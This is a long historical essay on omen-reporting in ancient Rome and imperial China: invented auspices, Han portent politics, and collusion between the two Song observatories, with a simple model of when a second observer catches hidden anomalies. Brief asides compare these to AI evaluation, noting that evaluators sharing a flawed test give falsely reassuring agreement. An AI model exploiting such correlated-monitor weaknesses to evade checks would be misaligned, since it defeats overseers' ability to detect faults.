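In 44 BC Mark Antony was both consul and augur. Caesar, then dictator, wanted Dolabella to replace him as consul when he left on campaign. On 1 January Antony told the Senate that he would use the auspices to prevent or invalidate the election. The election went ahead, and near the end Antony pronounced the augurs' formula "on another day", which meant a bad sign had appeared.

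Cicero pointed out that an augur could report only signs that turned up by chance, which nobody can predict months ahead. As consul, Antony could have watched the sky, but he would have had to say so before the voting started, and he never claimed to have done it. Cicero asked what Antony had seen or heard, and concluded that Antony had lied.

This account comes from a written attack on Antony, so it does not describe his motives fairly. But Driediger-Murphy argues that the attack would have failed if Antony could have answered that he had followed the rules. Cicero also expected readers to be shocked that an augur had faked a sign, which is hard to explain if everyone accepted faking. After Caesar's murder in March, Dolabella took office, and Antony accepted him as his colleague despite having announced the sign himself.

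### Why automatic force invites invention

Making a report binding stops the recipient from ignoring it, at least on paper, but also makes a false report more valuable. Suppose that a magistrate gains 100 from blocking a law and loses 20, in risk of punishment and disgrace, by inventing a sign. If the presiding magistrate could judge each report for himself and gave way to one invented sign in ten, an invented sign would bring an average gain of 10, which is less than the loss. If he has to give way every time, the gain is the full 100. In general, there is a net gain from inventing a sign when *qV* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the chance that the report takes effect, *V* is the value of the effect and *c* is the expected loss from inventing it. Making reports binding raises *q* to 1. A rule that made a bad AI test result block a release would do the same, so *c* would have to be high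 to deter invented results.

In Rome, *c* was low. Under the rules, one man's word about the night sky was enough. Punishment was possible but erratic. In 55 BC the tribune Ateius announced terrible omens as the general Crassus left for a war in the east. Crassus ignored him and lost his army and his life. A censor, one of the officials who policed public morals, later disgraced Ateius for inventing the omens and held him responsible for the disaster. Cicero's brother Quintus, who defends divination in *On Divination*, finds it absurd to blame Ateius for the disaster, because Crassus was at fault if the omens were real, and false omens could not have caused anything.

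The announcements also stopped conveying information about the gods. Milo promised to watch the sky on every assembly day before he could know what would appear in it, so Metellus could learn from his notice only that Milo opposed Clodius, which Metellus already knew.

Caesar then had less reason to obey Bibulus. If Bibulus could repeat his announcement on every voting day, obeying him would keep Caesar's laws from ever passing, while ignoring him only risked having them annulled later. Mitchell thinks that probably no magistrate before Caesar had gone ahead with an assembly after a colleague announced that he had watched the sky. If Cicero's hostile account is right, Caesar's ally Vatinius, a tribune, told the Senate in advance that the augurs' rulings would not stop him.

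It is less clear that Caesar disobeyed because he thought the signs were false. His supporters also used force against tribunes who tried to veto his laws, and their vetoes did not depend on signs in the sky, so he might well have ignored real lightning too. People still sometimes obeyed reports of bad signs after 59 BC, or Metellus would not have needed to take the back ways.

### Cicero's defence, and the historians'

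In Cicero's *On Divination*, the character named Cicero does not believe that signs reveal the future. He says that Roman augurs keep up their rites and laws out of respect for popular opinion and because of their "great service to the State". He thinks augural law began in a real belief in divination and survived because it was politically useful. The article *Cicero and Divination* finds unresolved contradictions in the dialogue, so the character may not speak for the author throughout.

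He describes how little observation the practice still involved. Before a battle or a vote, an official would ask his assistant whether there was "silence", meaning no flaw in the auspices, and the assistant would say yes without looking round. Then they watched caged chickens eat. A crumb falling from a beak counted as an excellent sign, and the birds were so hungry that a crumb nearly always fell. The general Marcellus, an augur himself, said that when he didn't want signs to interfere with his plans, he travelled in a closed litter to avoid seeing them.

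Yet the same character says that two consuls who put to sea against the auspices deserved to die because they had shown contempt for the established religion. The institution worked only if people obeyed it, including those who did not believe in it. In *Laws*, Cicero says that magistrates had the auspices so that they could prevent many useless assemblies with plausible delays.

Some modern historians defend the veto on similar grounds. Since an announcement covered only one day, it delayed a vote but didn't defeat the proposal, and a determined majority could try again. Dickinson College Commentaries adds that the threat of a religious veto gave politicians a strong reason to win broad agreement before a major decision. Driediger-Murphy suggests that pressure from colleagues normally kept magistrates from overusing the veto, until such restraints broke down in Cicero's time. Cicero claimed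 that the laws behind obnuntiatio had survived for almost a century without violation.

The early record is too poor to test this. Mitchell finds no documented case before 59 BC in which a magistrate used sky-watching to stop an assembly. Perhaps magistrates used it rarely and responsibly, or perhaps the accounts are lost. The defence is also an argument for a delaying veto, which Rome could have had without referring to the sky. If everyone understood the announcement as a formal objection, it deceived nobody. But a magistrate who really saw lightning, and believed the gods were warning Rome, had to announce it in the same words as one who had seen nothing.

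## Han China: portents as political criticism

Officials of the Han dynasty, which ruled China from 206 BC to AD 220 with one interruption, could respond to a bad sign only by writing to the emperor and trying to persuade him, whereas a Roman magistrate who announced one could legally stop a vote. But they could appeal to a theory that emperors themselves used in their edicts, in which disturbances in the sky were Heaven's answer to bad government. Anyone who wrote about an eclipse could therefore also ask what the emperor had done to cause it.

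### Why Heaven sent signs

Dong Zhongshu, who taught that Heaven warns a bad ruler before it ruins him, tried to explain how a ruler's conduct could affect the sky. Plucking a string on one lute makes the matching string on a nearby lute sound, though nothing visible connects them. Dong thought that unseen causes link other things of the same kind in the same way. *Don't Listen to the Sceptics* (Morgan 2019) explains the resulting doctrine of "stimulus and response", in which misconduct on earth was the stimulus and a disturbance in the sky was the response. The sun was the ruler's counterpart in the sky, so a solar eclipse pointed to him. The *天文志* (Chinese Text Project), the treatise on the heavens from the *History of the Han*, compares such signs to shadows and echoes and says that a wise ruler who corrects his conduct will escape the calamity.

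Unlike the Assyrians, many Chinese scholars thought that ritual alone would fail. *The Rhetoric and Ritual of Celestial Signs in Early Imperial China* (Chapman 2015) discusses a story in which Duke Jing of Qi sees a comet and sends for a man to exorcise it. His minister Yan Ying tells him that the comet is there because he drinks, governs badly and prefers flatterers to wise men, and that it will come back if he doesn't change. The story is set in the 6th century BC, but around 27 BC Liu Xiang, a Han scholar who wrote to his own emperor about omens, compiled the book that contains it.

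Some experts doubted that eclipses were signs at all. Sima Qian, who directed the astronomical office around 100 BC, couldn't predict solar eclipses, but a century of records convinced him that they came at regular times. He argued that astronomers should interpret only departures from this regularity. Two centuries later Ban Zhao, who completed the treatise on the heavens, disagreed. She knew that astronomers could predict lunar eclipses, yet she refused to call them proper motion. She quoted an old saying that there are no eclipses when the world is at peace.

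Criticising the emperor in this way was dangerous. After a fire damaged the shrine of the dynasty's founder in 135 BC, Emperor Wu almost had Dong executed for his comments on it. In *The Hermeneutics of Omens*, Cai (2015) cites a tradition that Dong never discussed disasters and portents again.

### Who observed and who interpreted

Official astrologers and diviners had permanent posts at court. When a planet moved strangely, they described the movement, performed a divination and made a prediction, but they seldom connected the movement with a current policy. The emperor also hired "masters of methods", who advised him privately on spirits and immortality. Scholar-officials trained in the classics produced most political interpretations. They sent the emperor memorials (formal letters) that explained a portent and asked him to act on it.

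The main critics came from outside the Astronomical Bureau. Of fifteen prominent writers of omen memorials in the Former Han (206 BC to AD 9), Morgan finds only one, Liu Xin, who ever worked there, and he joined decades after his memorial. Morgan thinks the court kept the Bureau partly as a loyal, professional check on wild claims by officials and rebels.

Pankenier (2012) notes in *On the Reliability of Han Dynasty Solar Eclipse Records* that almost any official could report a portent and give an opinion on it. Some reports came from far outside the capital, Chang'an. The eclipse of 3 January 56 BC, for example, was not visible there, but it covered most of the sun near modern Pyongyang, where the Han had a commandery. Emperors also invited criticism themselves. By Morgan's count, they responded to an eclipse on 20 occasions between AD 23 and 618 by asking for written criticism, often anonymous,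 and promising that no subject was off limits.

This system was more open than Assyria's, but Han scholars had no equivalent of the Assyrians' standard tablets. They argued from classics that every educated man had read, and they had no agreed rules for applying these texts to a particular comet or fire. Cai argues that this helped the scholars displace the technical specialists, but left them unable to keep out competitors or settle who was right. The interpretation that powerful people preferred usually prevailed.

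### The death of Zhai Fangjin

In 7 BC, by the traditional account, someone reported that Mars was standing still in the constellation Heart. Heart has three stars, in Scorpius. The brightest represented the king of heaven, and the stars on either side represented his sons. Mars was a sign of disorder. According to the treatise on the heavens, a country would suffer disaster if Mars stayed in its part of the sky for three months, war after five months, and the loss of half its territory after seven. Chang and Huang (1990), in *Politics Under the Influence of Astronomy in Ancient China*, explain that Mars in Heart meant either the chancellor would fall or the emperor would die.

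Emperor Cheng could have followed the famous example of Lord Jing of Song. *Sky Signal* (Liu, 2020) retells how Jing faced the same omen in 480 BC. His astrologer offered to transfer the danger to the chancellor, the people or the harvest, but Jing said he would rather die, and that night Mars moved away.

Emperor Cheng let the danger fall on his chancellor, Zhai Fangjin, who had held the office for nine years and made many enemies by enforcing the law strictly. Ouyang (歐陽, 2024), in *隱沒於星光後的天文黑暗史*, an article in a Taipei astronomy magazine, recounts that an official who knew the stars said a great minister should bear the disaster. The emperor issued an edict criticising Zhai's work, and Zhai killed himself, but the emperor still died about a month later.

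Chang and Huang calculated Mars's actual position and found that it was between Corvus and Virgo, far from Scorpius. They concluded that someone had invented the report for political ends. Ouyang cites a later study by Liu Ciyuan and Wu Limin that complicates this conclusion. It found that Mars had passed only 0.2 degrees from Gamma Virginis, which Chinese astronomers called the Eastern Upper Minister, so an astrologer could easily have applied this real event to a chancellor. One early phrase about the event also places Mars in a "lodge", or section of the sky, without naming Heart, so a later writer may have confused this event with Mars's real stay in Heart two years afterwards.

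If so, Zhai's enemies may not have invented anything. They could have used a true observation of Mars beside the minister's star to get rid of him. In that case, the distortion at court was a biased interpretation, and the false position entered the record later.

This version is easier to believe than outright invention, because Zhai could have seen that an invented report was false. Heart is about 60 degrees from Gamma Virginis, and Mars is easy to see. Zhai knew astrology and had good reason to look. Chang and Huang suggest that people may not have questioned the report because they believed a planet could depart from its predicted course if Heaven willed it. That belief explains why they would accept an unexpected position, but not why they would fail to notice where Mars was. They may have noticed and been too frightened to tell the emperor.

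Historians also had a reason to prefer Heart. The emperor died soon after Zhai, so a sign of an emperor's death made a better story than a sign about a minister. Some historians openly selected records in this way. Wei Shou, who wrote a dynastic history in the 6th century AD, explained that he deleted the signs that did not match later events.

### How to check an ancient sky

The sun, moon and planets move so regularly that astronomers can calculate where they were on almost any day in the last few thousand years. To test a Chinese record, they first convert its date, usually given as a year of the emperor's reign, a month and a day in a repeating cycle of sixty. They then calculate what an observer in the capital could have seen and compare that with the record. They can't check records of meteors, strange clouds or most comets this way. The court chronicles of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644)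 contain 6,625 records of events in the sky, and astronomers can check fewer than half of them.

A record can fail the test without being a lie. The *History of the Han* puts one eclipse on a 己酉 day in the sixth month, which seems impossible, but there was an eclipse on a 乙酉 day in the third month. Pankenier concludes that a scribe wrote "six" for "three" and 己 for the similar character 乙. The eclipse near Pyongyang would also look false to someone who calculated the view only from Chang'an.

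Pankenier summarises Homer Dubs's older study of solar eclipses between 206 BC and AD 23. Dubs found 83 that were large enough for observers at the capital to see. The official histories contain 55 eclipses, so about 28 are missing.

| Solar eclipses, 206 BC to AD 23 | Number |
|---|---|
| Observable at the capital | 83 |
| Recorded | 55 |
| Recorded correctly | 38 |
| Fit a real eclipse, usually after a slight correction | 14 |
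| Hopelessly wrong | at most 3 |
| Not recorded | 28 |

Pankenier checked all 127 solar eclipses recorded during the Han and found no false report that was provably political. The best candidate is an eclipse dated to 186 BC, when the unpopular Empress Lü held power. Dubs thought officials had made it up to warn her. But Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later, mentions only the real total eclipse of 181 BC, when the empress told her attendants, "this is because of me". The false eclipse appears in a history compiled 150 years after Sima Qian's, so Pankenier thinks a later writer probably added it.

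The law may help explain why officials made up so few eclipse reports. Dubs found that falsely reporting a portent was a capital crime, and that the state executed one high official for falsely claiming that a fire had damaged government buildings. A Roman who falsely reported lightning risked much less. A false eclipse report was also easier to expose, because thousands of people could see that the sun was still whole.

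The 28 missing eclipses are harder to explain. Clouds must have hidden some of them. Carelessness seems less likely as a general explanation, because in 16 BC observers detected an eclipse that covered only 8% of the sun's diameter. But clouds would have caused more scattered gaps, and Dubs noticed that the records include every plainly visible eclipse for long periods, twice for over half a century, and miss whole groups at other times. The groups could be missing because archives burned, an office worked badly for some years, or officials chose not to report them, and recalculating the eclipses can't establish which.

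Recalculation gives a worse result for records of Mars in Heart. Liu Ciyuan and Wu Limin collected 25 of these from the official histories, and Liu reports that more than half were wrong. Some were a few years off, some contained copying errors and some were completely false.

A rough calculation suggests that the historians missed about half of the real cases or more. Mars stops twice in every cycle of about 26 months, once when it turns back and once when it resumes its course. The lodge Heart covers about 5 of the 360 degrees that Mars travels through. If the stops were evenly spread, Mars would stop there about once every 77 years, or about 24 times between 206 BC and the end of the Ming in 1644. At most 12 of the records are correct, although some of the misdated ones may refer to real cases.

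### What error rates say about fraud

Ming dynasty records are much more accurate. Ma and Liu, in *Celestial Events Recorded in Memoir of Ming Dynasty*, checked 2,622 records of the moon and planets approaching or covering other bodies and found 107 errors, a rate of 4.1%. For 655 such records from the Han, Wei and Jin dynasties, the rate was 29%. The Ming chronicles survive almost complete and are closer to the original reports than the Han records, which passed through more hands.

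Ma and Liu attribute the Ming errors mainly to compiling and copying. In the Chinese journal version of the study, *《明实录》天象记录的统计分析* (Liu and Ma [刘 and 马], 2018), they add that the original records numbered the days of the month and that compilers later converted these into the sixty-day cycle. They also found that observers usually dated observations made before dawn to the previous day. A modern researcher who didn't know this would find the moon in the wrong place and might blame the observer.

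The 29% error rate means that about 190 of the 655 early records were wrong. Even if ten of these were deliberate inventions, only about 5% of the wrong records would be frauds. The fact that Mars was not in Heart in 7 BC is therefore weak evidence of fraud by itself. Most of the evidence against Zhai's enemies is their motive and what happened to him.

A low error rate shows little about omissions. Ma and Liu found that the Ming chronicles contain about 38 sky records a year until 1521 and about seven a year after that. The Astronomical Bureau was still working well, so they attributed most of the drop to changes in how historians compiled the chronicles. The later records could all be accurate and still leave out much of what the observers had reported.

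Of 231 lunar eclipse entries in the Ming chronicles, eight have a note that clouds hid the eclipse, and 11 have a note that the expected eclipse did not happen. These notes are signs of honest record-keeping. Without them, a modern researcher might mistake a failed forecast for an invented observation.

### Ministers who took the blame

In the theory of portents, omens were criticism of the emperor, but he could shift the blame to his officials. Cai finds that the practice of dismissing high officials, particularly chancellors, over omens began under Emperor Yuan (r. 48–33 BC). Under the next emperor, an official claimed in a memorial that Emperor Wen had dismissed a chancellor over an eclipse more than a century earlier. Cai found no record from Emperor Wen's time to support the claim, so the precedent may have been false.

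Emperors could also protect a minister by taking the blame for a portent themselves. Sometimes they had little real say, because other people controlled the court and wanted the minister gone. So the same portent could end one chancellor's career but not another's.

After AD 23, dismissals became more routine. Morgan counts 28 in response to solar eclipses: 21 of the defender-in-chief, five of the minister of education and two of the minister of works. Most of these men moved to another post, and many had asked to leave. In AD 179, Duan Ying offered to resign as defender-in-chief because of an eclipse, though he had been in office for little more than a month. The emperor took away his seal of office and sent him to the official in charge of law enforcement.

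A ruler could refuse to blame his ministers for portents. In 221, just after the Han fell, officials asked Emperor Wen of Wei to dismiss his defender-in-chief over an eclipse. He answered that such signs were a reprimand to the head of state, and he told them to stop impeaching his chief ministers for disasters. Blaming ministers was rather like the Assyrian use of a substitute king, since someone else suffered for a sign about the ruler. But the Assyrian scholars wrote openly about what they were doing, while a dismissed Han minister also had to accept blame for the disaster.

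### Wang Mang's good signs

Officials had much more to gain from inventing good signs. Wang Mang, a relative of the imperial family by marriage, took the throne in AD 9 and interrupted the dynasty for 14 years. According to the *History of the Han*, a white stone was found in a well in AD 6 with an order for him to become emperor written on it in red. Two years later a student named Ai Zhang made a bronze casket with documents in which Heaven passed the throne to Wang Mang. The documents also listed eleven men to serve as his ministers, and Ai Zhang had included himself. Wang Mang accepted the casket and gave him high office.

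After Wang Mang rewarded one forger, other people soon brought signs of their own in the hope of a title. There were so many that he ordered an investigation and jailed people whose signs were not among those he had officially published. The historians who tell this story served the restored Han dynasty, so they had good reason to make him look foolish, but his reliance on favourable signs is not in doubt.

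He seems to have believed in at least some of them. According to Ouyang, in AD 17 he had a bronze model of the Big Dipper made, about 60 centimetres long, that was supposed to defeat armies. When rebels attacked his burning palace six years later, he kept turning his seat to line up with the real Dipper's handle. He was still holding the model and his tokens of Heaven's favour when they found and killed him.

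Liu Xin, the scholar who had joined the Astronomical Bureau, also died because of a sign. He plotted against Wang Mang but delayed the revolt to wait for Venus to appear. Someone revealed the plot while he waited, and he killed himself. He would not have waited if he had only pretended to believe in portents.

### Did portents restrain emperors?

Hans Bielenstein, one of two historians who shaped the modern debate in the 1950s, counted the recorded portents for each reign and compared the totals. In his view, officials used portents to admonish rulers indirectly, so a reign with many recorded portents was one that officials disliked. He thought they rarely invented eclipses and mostly just left some out.

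Wolfram Eberhard argued that the whole practice of reporting portents was political and gave officials a check on the emperor's power. He pointed to edicts in which the emperor blamed a disturbance on his own lack of virtue and then announced a measure, such as cancelling debts in 85 and 79 BC or reducing luxury in 71 BC. Eberhard also thought that officials used portents against rival factions, and that some officials may not have believed in portents at all.

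Critics have mainly attacked the numbers. In 1977, Bielenstein and Nathan Sivin, a historian of Chinese science, published further comments on the use of statistics in this field. Pankenier once accepted Bielenstein's and Eberhard's conclusions but gave them up because of Martin Kern's objections. Kern pointed out that Bielenstein counted only bad omens and treated each reign as a single block, although practice changed within reigns. Many interpretations were also written decades after the event, too late to warn the emperor they concerned. The drop in the Ming sky records is another reason for caution, because a historian who counted by reign might have mistaken it for a sudden increase in loyalty.

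Cai accepts that officials criticised emperors through portents but denies that this restrained the emperors. She argues that such criticism had an effect only when the critic was already powerful, and that in practice officials used portents in bloody factional struggles. Scholars didn't even protect one another. The death of the chancellor Zhai Fangjin fits this view well, because the sign that led to it had threatened the emperor.

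Morgan tested Eberhard's claim by asking what an official could expect an emperor to do after an eclipse. He counted 195 responses of recurring types between AD 23 and 618, including 30 general amnesties, 20 invitations to criticise, 15 edicts in which the emperor admitted a lack of virtue, seven cuts in luxury and spending, and five tax cuts. Twenty-eight, about 14%, were dismissals. Morgan concludes that eclipses were a poor way to attack an enemy. He thinks they gave the emperor a ritual occasion to be humble, listen to criticism and act generously, or at least to be seen doing so.

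Morgan's count is better evidence than a few dramatic stories, but it doesn't refute Cai or Eberhard. They wrote about the Former Han, which ended before the count begins. The count also covers only solar eclipses, so it would have left out Zhai's death even if it had included that period. A faction might need only one well-timed portent to destroy an enemy, and that would matter even if hundreds of others led only to harmless amnesties.

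Eberhard's examples are weak evidence that portents restrained the government. The emperor in 85 BC was a child, and a regent governed for him. If the regent wanted to cancel debts, an edict about Heaven's displeasure gave him a good excuse, and the portent would have helped the government more than it restrained it.

The invitations to criticise are the best evidence that portents restrained emperors to some degree. An eclipse was taken as a sign that something was wrong, but it didn't identify the fault, and an emperor could respond with the same amnesty whatever he had done. Critics could name a particular tax, war or favourite in a memorial, and for a short time after an eclipse the emperor had promised to listen. It is harder to know how often emperors then changed their minds, because Morgan counted the invitations but not how emperors responded to the criticism.

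### When astronomers could predict eclipses

By the third century AD, astronomers had begun to predict solar eclipses with some success. This weakened the case for treating eclipses as omens, since one that astronomers could calculate years ahead was unlikely to be a response to the emperor's recent conduct. Historians still interpreted eclipses, but less often. They attached meanings to 57% of the solar eclipse reports in one history of the Later Han, but to only 31% in two later histories by the astronomer Li Chunfeng (602–670).

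Yet Li defended eclipse omens. He reversed the theory, making the eclipse the stimulus and the ruler's bad behaviour the response. An eclipse would leave a good ruler unharmed but make a tyrant worse. Morgan finds almost no sign that Li used this idea in his own work, and suspects that Li wanted to preserve the rituals and good deeds that people expected from an emperor after an eclipse.

Prediction also gave astronomers a new reason to distort their reports. They could get into trouble for missing an eclipse, and Ouyang suggests that they may therefore have preferred to predict too many. A false alarm carried little risk, because when a predicted eclipse failed to appear, officials could congratulate the emperor on having moved Heaven with his virtue. The poets Han Yu and Bai Juyi both wrote such congratulations.

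## Song and Qing China: rival observatories and public tests

Almost any Han official could report a portent and say what it meant, but later dynasties tried to keep the study of the sky inside a government office. Sun describes the calendar as a jealously guarded imperial prerogative, because a change of calendar implied that Heaven had given its mandate to someone else. An outsider who could calculate eclipses or read omens was therefore a political danger, but also one of the few people who could tell the emperor that the official astronomers were wrong. The Song dynasty tried to do without such outsiders by having two official observatories check each other. The Qing settled a dispute between rival astronomers by having one of them make predictions that officials could check by measurement.

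### A closed profession

Chinese astronomers distinguished *li*, the calculation of regular events, from *tianwen*, the reading of irregular ones as omens. Governments worried more about the omens. The Tang dynasty (618–907) let students who measured the sky for the government report anything unusual, but forbade them to interpret it or to read books on omens. The Ming dynasty later banned the study of the heavens outside its astronomical bureau and made the bureau's jobs hereditary.

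Under a regulation of 1275, the Bureau of Astronomy of the Mongol-founded Yuan dynasty examined its students every three years. The Bureau had sections for omens, calculation, divination, measurement and timekeeping. Students of calculation had to work out the solar eclipses of 1180–1185, and students of omens had to draw about 360 stars from memory. Students who got the technical questions right then competed on the eloquence of their essays. None of the sample questions for the omen section were about what omens meant, probably because senior experts kept that work for themselves.

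The secrecy was only partial. The omen chapters of earlier official histories circulated widely, and people could take rubbings of a star chart carved in stone at Suzhou in 1247. Outsiders could therefore learn a good deal, but they had no legal right to use what they learned.

Astronomers' posts under the Yuan were not hereditary, but astronomers often learned the work at home, and Bureau officials could place a son or grandson there as a student. In such a small profession, anyone checking an astronomer's work was likely to be a colleague or relative.

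### Two observatories in one city

The Song dynasty (960–1279) had a Directorate of Astronomy and a second observatory, the Astronomical Institute, inside the palace. Shen Kuo, a scholar and official who took charge of the Directorate in 1072, described both in his *Brush Talks from Dream Brook*. Project Gutenberg hosts the relevant chapters as *夢溪筆談, Volume 07-10* (2005).

The Institute had its own water clock, observing platform and bronze armillary sphere, a set of nested rings for measuring positions in the sky. Every night its staff recorded any good or bad signs, notable clouds and the positions of the stars. Their report had to reach the inner palace before the gates of the palace city opened each morning. The Directorate's report arrived afterwards, and officials compared the two to guard against false reports.

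The palace staff couldn't copy the Directorate's report because they had to hand in their own before it could arrive. The Directorate's observers were on the other side of locked gates.

According to Shen, the two staffs got around this by secretly agreeing on what to write. They had done it for so long that everyone inside and outside the court knew, and nobody found it strange. They collected their salaries without observing the sun, moon or planets, whose positions they copied from a simple set of tables.

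An astronomer who copied a planet's predicted positions from a table would never report that the planet had strayed from its predicted course. Two offices that copied from the same tables would submit matching positions even if their staffs had not colluded. Two AI evaluators who relied on the same flawed test would have a similar problem.

Shen exposed the fraud and six men lost their posts, but he says the abuse soon returned. He was not a neutral witness, since the Directorate's staff had obstructed his work and he compiled the book after his career had ended in disgrace. Still, his account is easier to believe because he admits his own purge achieved little.

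### What became of Shen's reforms

Shen wanted to base a new calendar on new observations. He brought in Wei Pu, a talented commoner, and planned for observers to record the positions of the moon and the five visible planets three times a night for five years. He expected to lose about two years to cloud and to times when a planet was up only in daylight. The remaining three would have given more than 3,000 sets of positions. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shen Kua* (2008) says that nobody in Europe proposed observations of this kind until Tycho Brahe, five centuries later.

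The Directorate's staff prevented the observations. According to Shen, they had inherited their posts, knew nothing about calendars and hated Wei for being better than they were. They repeatedly brought legal cases against him. Wei survived these attacks, but without the observations he could only patch the old planetary tables. Shen thought the revised tables were right five or six times out of ten.

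Evidence did settle one dispute, over a new calendar that moved the winter solstice by a little over half a day. Critics said there was no visible proof of when a season began. Officials tested the change by measuring the noon shadow of a gnomon, an upright pole. The official start of winter comes as long before the solstice as the start of spring comes after it, so the shadows on those two days should be equally long. The lengths differed on the old dates but matched when the officials shifted the dates by half a day, and the critics gave in.

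In 1076, a year after it came into use, the new calendar predicted a lunar eclipse that did not occur. Shen then asked that students at the observatory of the Hanlin Academy, apparently the one in the palace, carry out his programme of observations instead. This might have made the second observatory a real check on the first, but in 1077 a political enemy had him impeached over a tax measure, and nothing came of the plan. The government replaced his armillary sphere in 1082 and his calendar in 1094. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography credits him with considerable influence on the great calendar of 1280, whose author, Guo Shoujing, carried out the sustained observations that Shen had wanted.

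Outsiders with less powerful friends than Wei found it even harder to get a hearing. Shen tells of a man named Li who, in the 1040s, built a wooden figure that caught rats and killed them with an iron tablet. Li gave it to a prince, who took him into his household. When the astronomers predicted a lunar eclipse, Li offered to prevent it by magic. Nobody saw an eclipse that night, and the amazed prince told the emperor. Li then confessed that he had only found an error in the official eclipse tables. He had pretended to be a magician because he was too humble to approach the court directly.

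The Directorate changed its tables and made Li a student. But in 1068 the corrected tables predicted a solar eclipse that did not happen, and the court punished the astronomers. When they reversed the correction, the tables were again wrong about the 1040s eclipse that Li had been right about. Wei later found the underlying mistake in the old method, which treated the sun as moving at a constant speed.

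### The arithmetic of a second observer

Suppose two observers see every anomaly and each hides 20% of them. If they choose independently, both hide a given anomaly 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the second observer copies the first, this rises to 20%, the same as with only one observer.

| Of 100 anomalies | Both report | Only one reports | Neither reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers choose independently | 64 | 32 | 4 |
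| Second copies first half the time | 72 | 16 | 12 |
| Second always copies first | 80 | 0 | 20 |

If each observer hides a share *h* of anomalies, and the second copies the first in a share *c* of cases and decides independently in the rest, both hide the same anomaly in a share *ch* + (1 − *c*)*h*² of cases.

The emperor could see how often the two observers' reports differed, even though he couldn't see the anomalies that neither observer reported. Independent observers in this example disagree about 32 anomalies in 100. Even honest observers would sometimes disagree because of clouds and mistakes, so years of perfect agreement between the two Song observatories should have worried the court.

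If the observers are independent, their disagreements can show how many anomalies both of them hid. In the example, each observer reports 16 anomalies that the other doesn't, and both report another 64. The estimated number that neither reported is 16 × 16 / 64 = 4, which is correct. With copying, the same calculation gives 0 when the true number is 20. The emperor would then miss 20 anomalies and have false evidence that he had missed none.

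Observers who fear the same person are not fully independent, even if they are kept apart. Suppose half of all anomalies could offend someone powerful, and each observer hides 40% of those and none of the others. Each then hides 20% of all anomalies. Even if the observers have never spoken to each other, both hide the same anomaly 8% of the time, twice the 4% expected if their omissions were independent.

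### What independence requires

A second observer is worth having only if he has his own staff, pay and instruments and cannot confer with the first. The Song observatories came closest to this with their instruments. Their armillary spheres had different designs and different faults. Shen found the Directorate's too crude and the Institute's too hard to use. But both offices ultimately served and depended on the same emperor, and the locked gates kept their staffs apart only at night. In the story about his father's sin, Sennacherib was stricter and did not let his groups of diviners speak to one another at all.

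The Song staffs also had little reason to disagree. If their reports differed, an investigation could have found either office at fault, so both were safer when the reports matched. In Assyria, by contrast, scholars could show the king they were better than a rival by exposing the rival's false sighting of Venus. The Song court could have created a similar motive by rewarding whichever office was right.

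The Yuan came closer to having independent observers, though independence was probably not their aim. In 1271 they founded a separate bureau for astronomers from Central and West Asia, who worked in the Islamic tradition and had little to do with the training of their Chinese colleagues. These astronomers used different tables, so they would not automatically make the same errors. The official Chinese calendar was about a century old by then, and comparison with the Muslim astronomers' predictions helped show how inaccurate it had become.

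Even so, the government was slow to act. Cao Zhengui, who headed the calculation section of the Chinese bureau, asked for permission to revise the calendar in 1274. Nine months later he still had no answer and wrote again, warning that the bureau might fail in important state business. This petition also failed. The ruler, Qubilai, approved a reform only in 1276, after he had conquered the Song.

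### The Calendar Case

Muslim astronomers still had their own section in the Astronomical Bureau when the Manchus took Beijing in 1644 and established the Qing dynasty there. The Manchus put the Bureau under Johann Adam Schall von Bell, a Jesuit missionary who used European methods. *Revisiting the Calendar Case (1664-1669)* (Jami, 2015) describes the long conflict that followed.

Wu Mingxuan, the head of the Muslim Section and one of Schall's main opponents, challenged Schall's calendar in 1657, particularly on when Mercury would appear, and was wrong. Cullen (2023), in *The letter of Gabriel de Magalhães 2 January 1669*, adds that the emperor condemned Wu to death for this, and that Wu survived only because the emperor granted a general pardon to celebrate the Empress Dowager's recovery from smallpox. In the same year Schall had the Muslim Section closed. The section had given the court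 a second set of predictions from different methods, so closing it removed the people best placed to catch Schall's mistakes as well as a personal enemy.

Yang Guangxian, a scholar who held no office, began attacking the Jesuits in writing in 1659. Schall was a favourite of the emperor, and the attacks failed. By 1664 that emperor was dead, and four regents ruled for his young son, Kangxi. Yang now accused the Jesuits of sedition, and the government arrested Schall and three other missionaries. On 15 April 1665 the regents received a proposal to dismember eight officials of the Bureau, including Schall and five Chinese Christians. A strong earthquake struck the next day, which may be one reason the regents ordered a review. They pardoned Schall for his past service but had the five Chinese Christians beheaded.

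Yang's accusations mixed politics, religion and astronomy. The historian Huang Yi-Long, whose work Jami reviews, thinks the most damaging one concerned a funeral. In 1658 the Bureau chose the time for burying an infant prince, but two officials at the Board of Rites mistranslated it from Chinese into Manchu, and the funeral took place at an unlucky hour. Yang later claimed that this had caused the deaths of the prince's mother and then of the emperor, although both had died of smallpox. He held Schall responsible and also attacked the Bureau's method for choosing the time and place. Schall could not have refuted these charges by predicting an eclipse correctly.

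The regents put Yang in charge of the Bureau, although he protested that he lacked the technical skill. Wu returned to work on the calendar. Yang then tried to revive a way of detecting the seasons that Shen had described six centuries earlier. Astronomers buried pipes filled with reed ash in a closed room. When a new season began, its *qi*, or vital breath, was supposed to rise from the earth and blow the ash out of one of the pipes.

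The experiment failed for three years. According to a letter by the Jesuit Gabriel de Magalhães, Yang admitted this and explained that the correct method had been lost for 1,200 years. The admission is to Yang's credit, since someone in a closed room could easily have faked a success by blowing on the ash. But Magalhães adds that Yang made it unwillingly, while ill, because his Manchu co-director was afraid of being blamed for the failure.

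### Three shadows in December

In August 1668 Wu complained about faults in the Bureau's old system and asked for new instruments. The Board of Rites recommended four years of observations. Kangxi, who was 14 and had begun to assert himself against the regent Oboi, told Wu to prepare a calendar for the next year immediately. He also wanted a second opinion, so on Christmas Day his officials summoned the Jesuits still under house arrest in Beijing, and the next day he questioned them himself.

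Schall had died in 1666, so his former assistant Ferdinand Verbiest spoke for Jesuit astronomy. Verbiest suggested a test in which he would announce the length of a gnomon's noon shadow in advance and officials would measure it. He made his first prediction for 27 December. The officials then demanded one for a different gnomon the next day, and one for the original gnomon the day after that. Verbiest passed all three tests.

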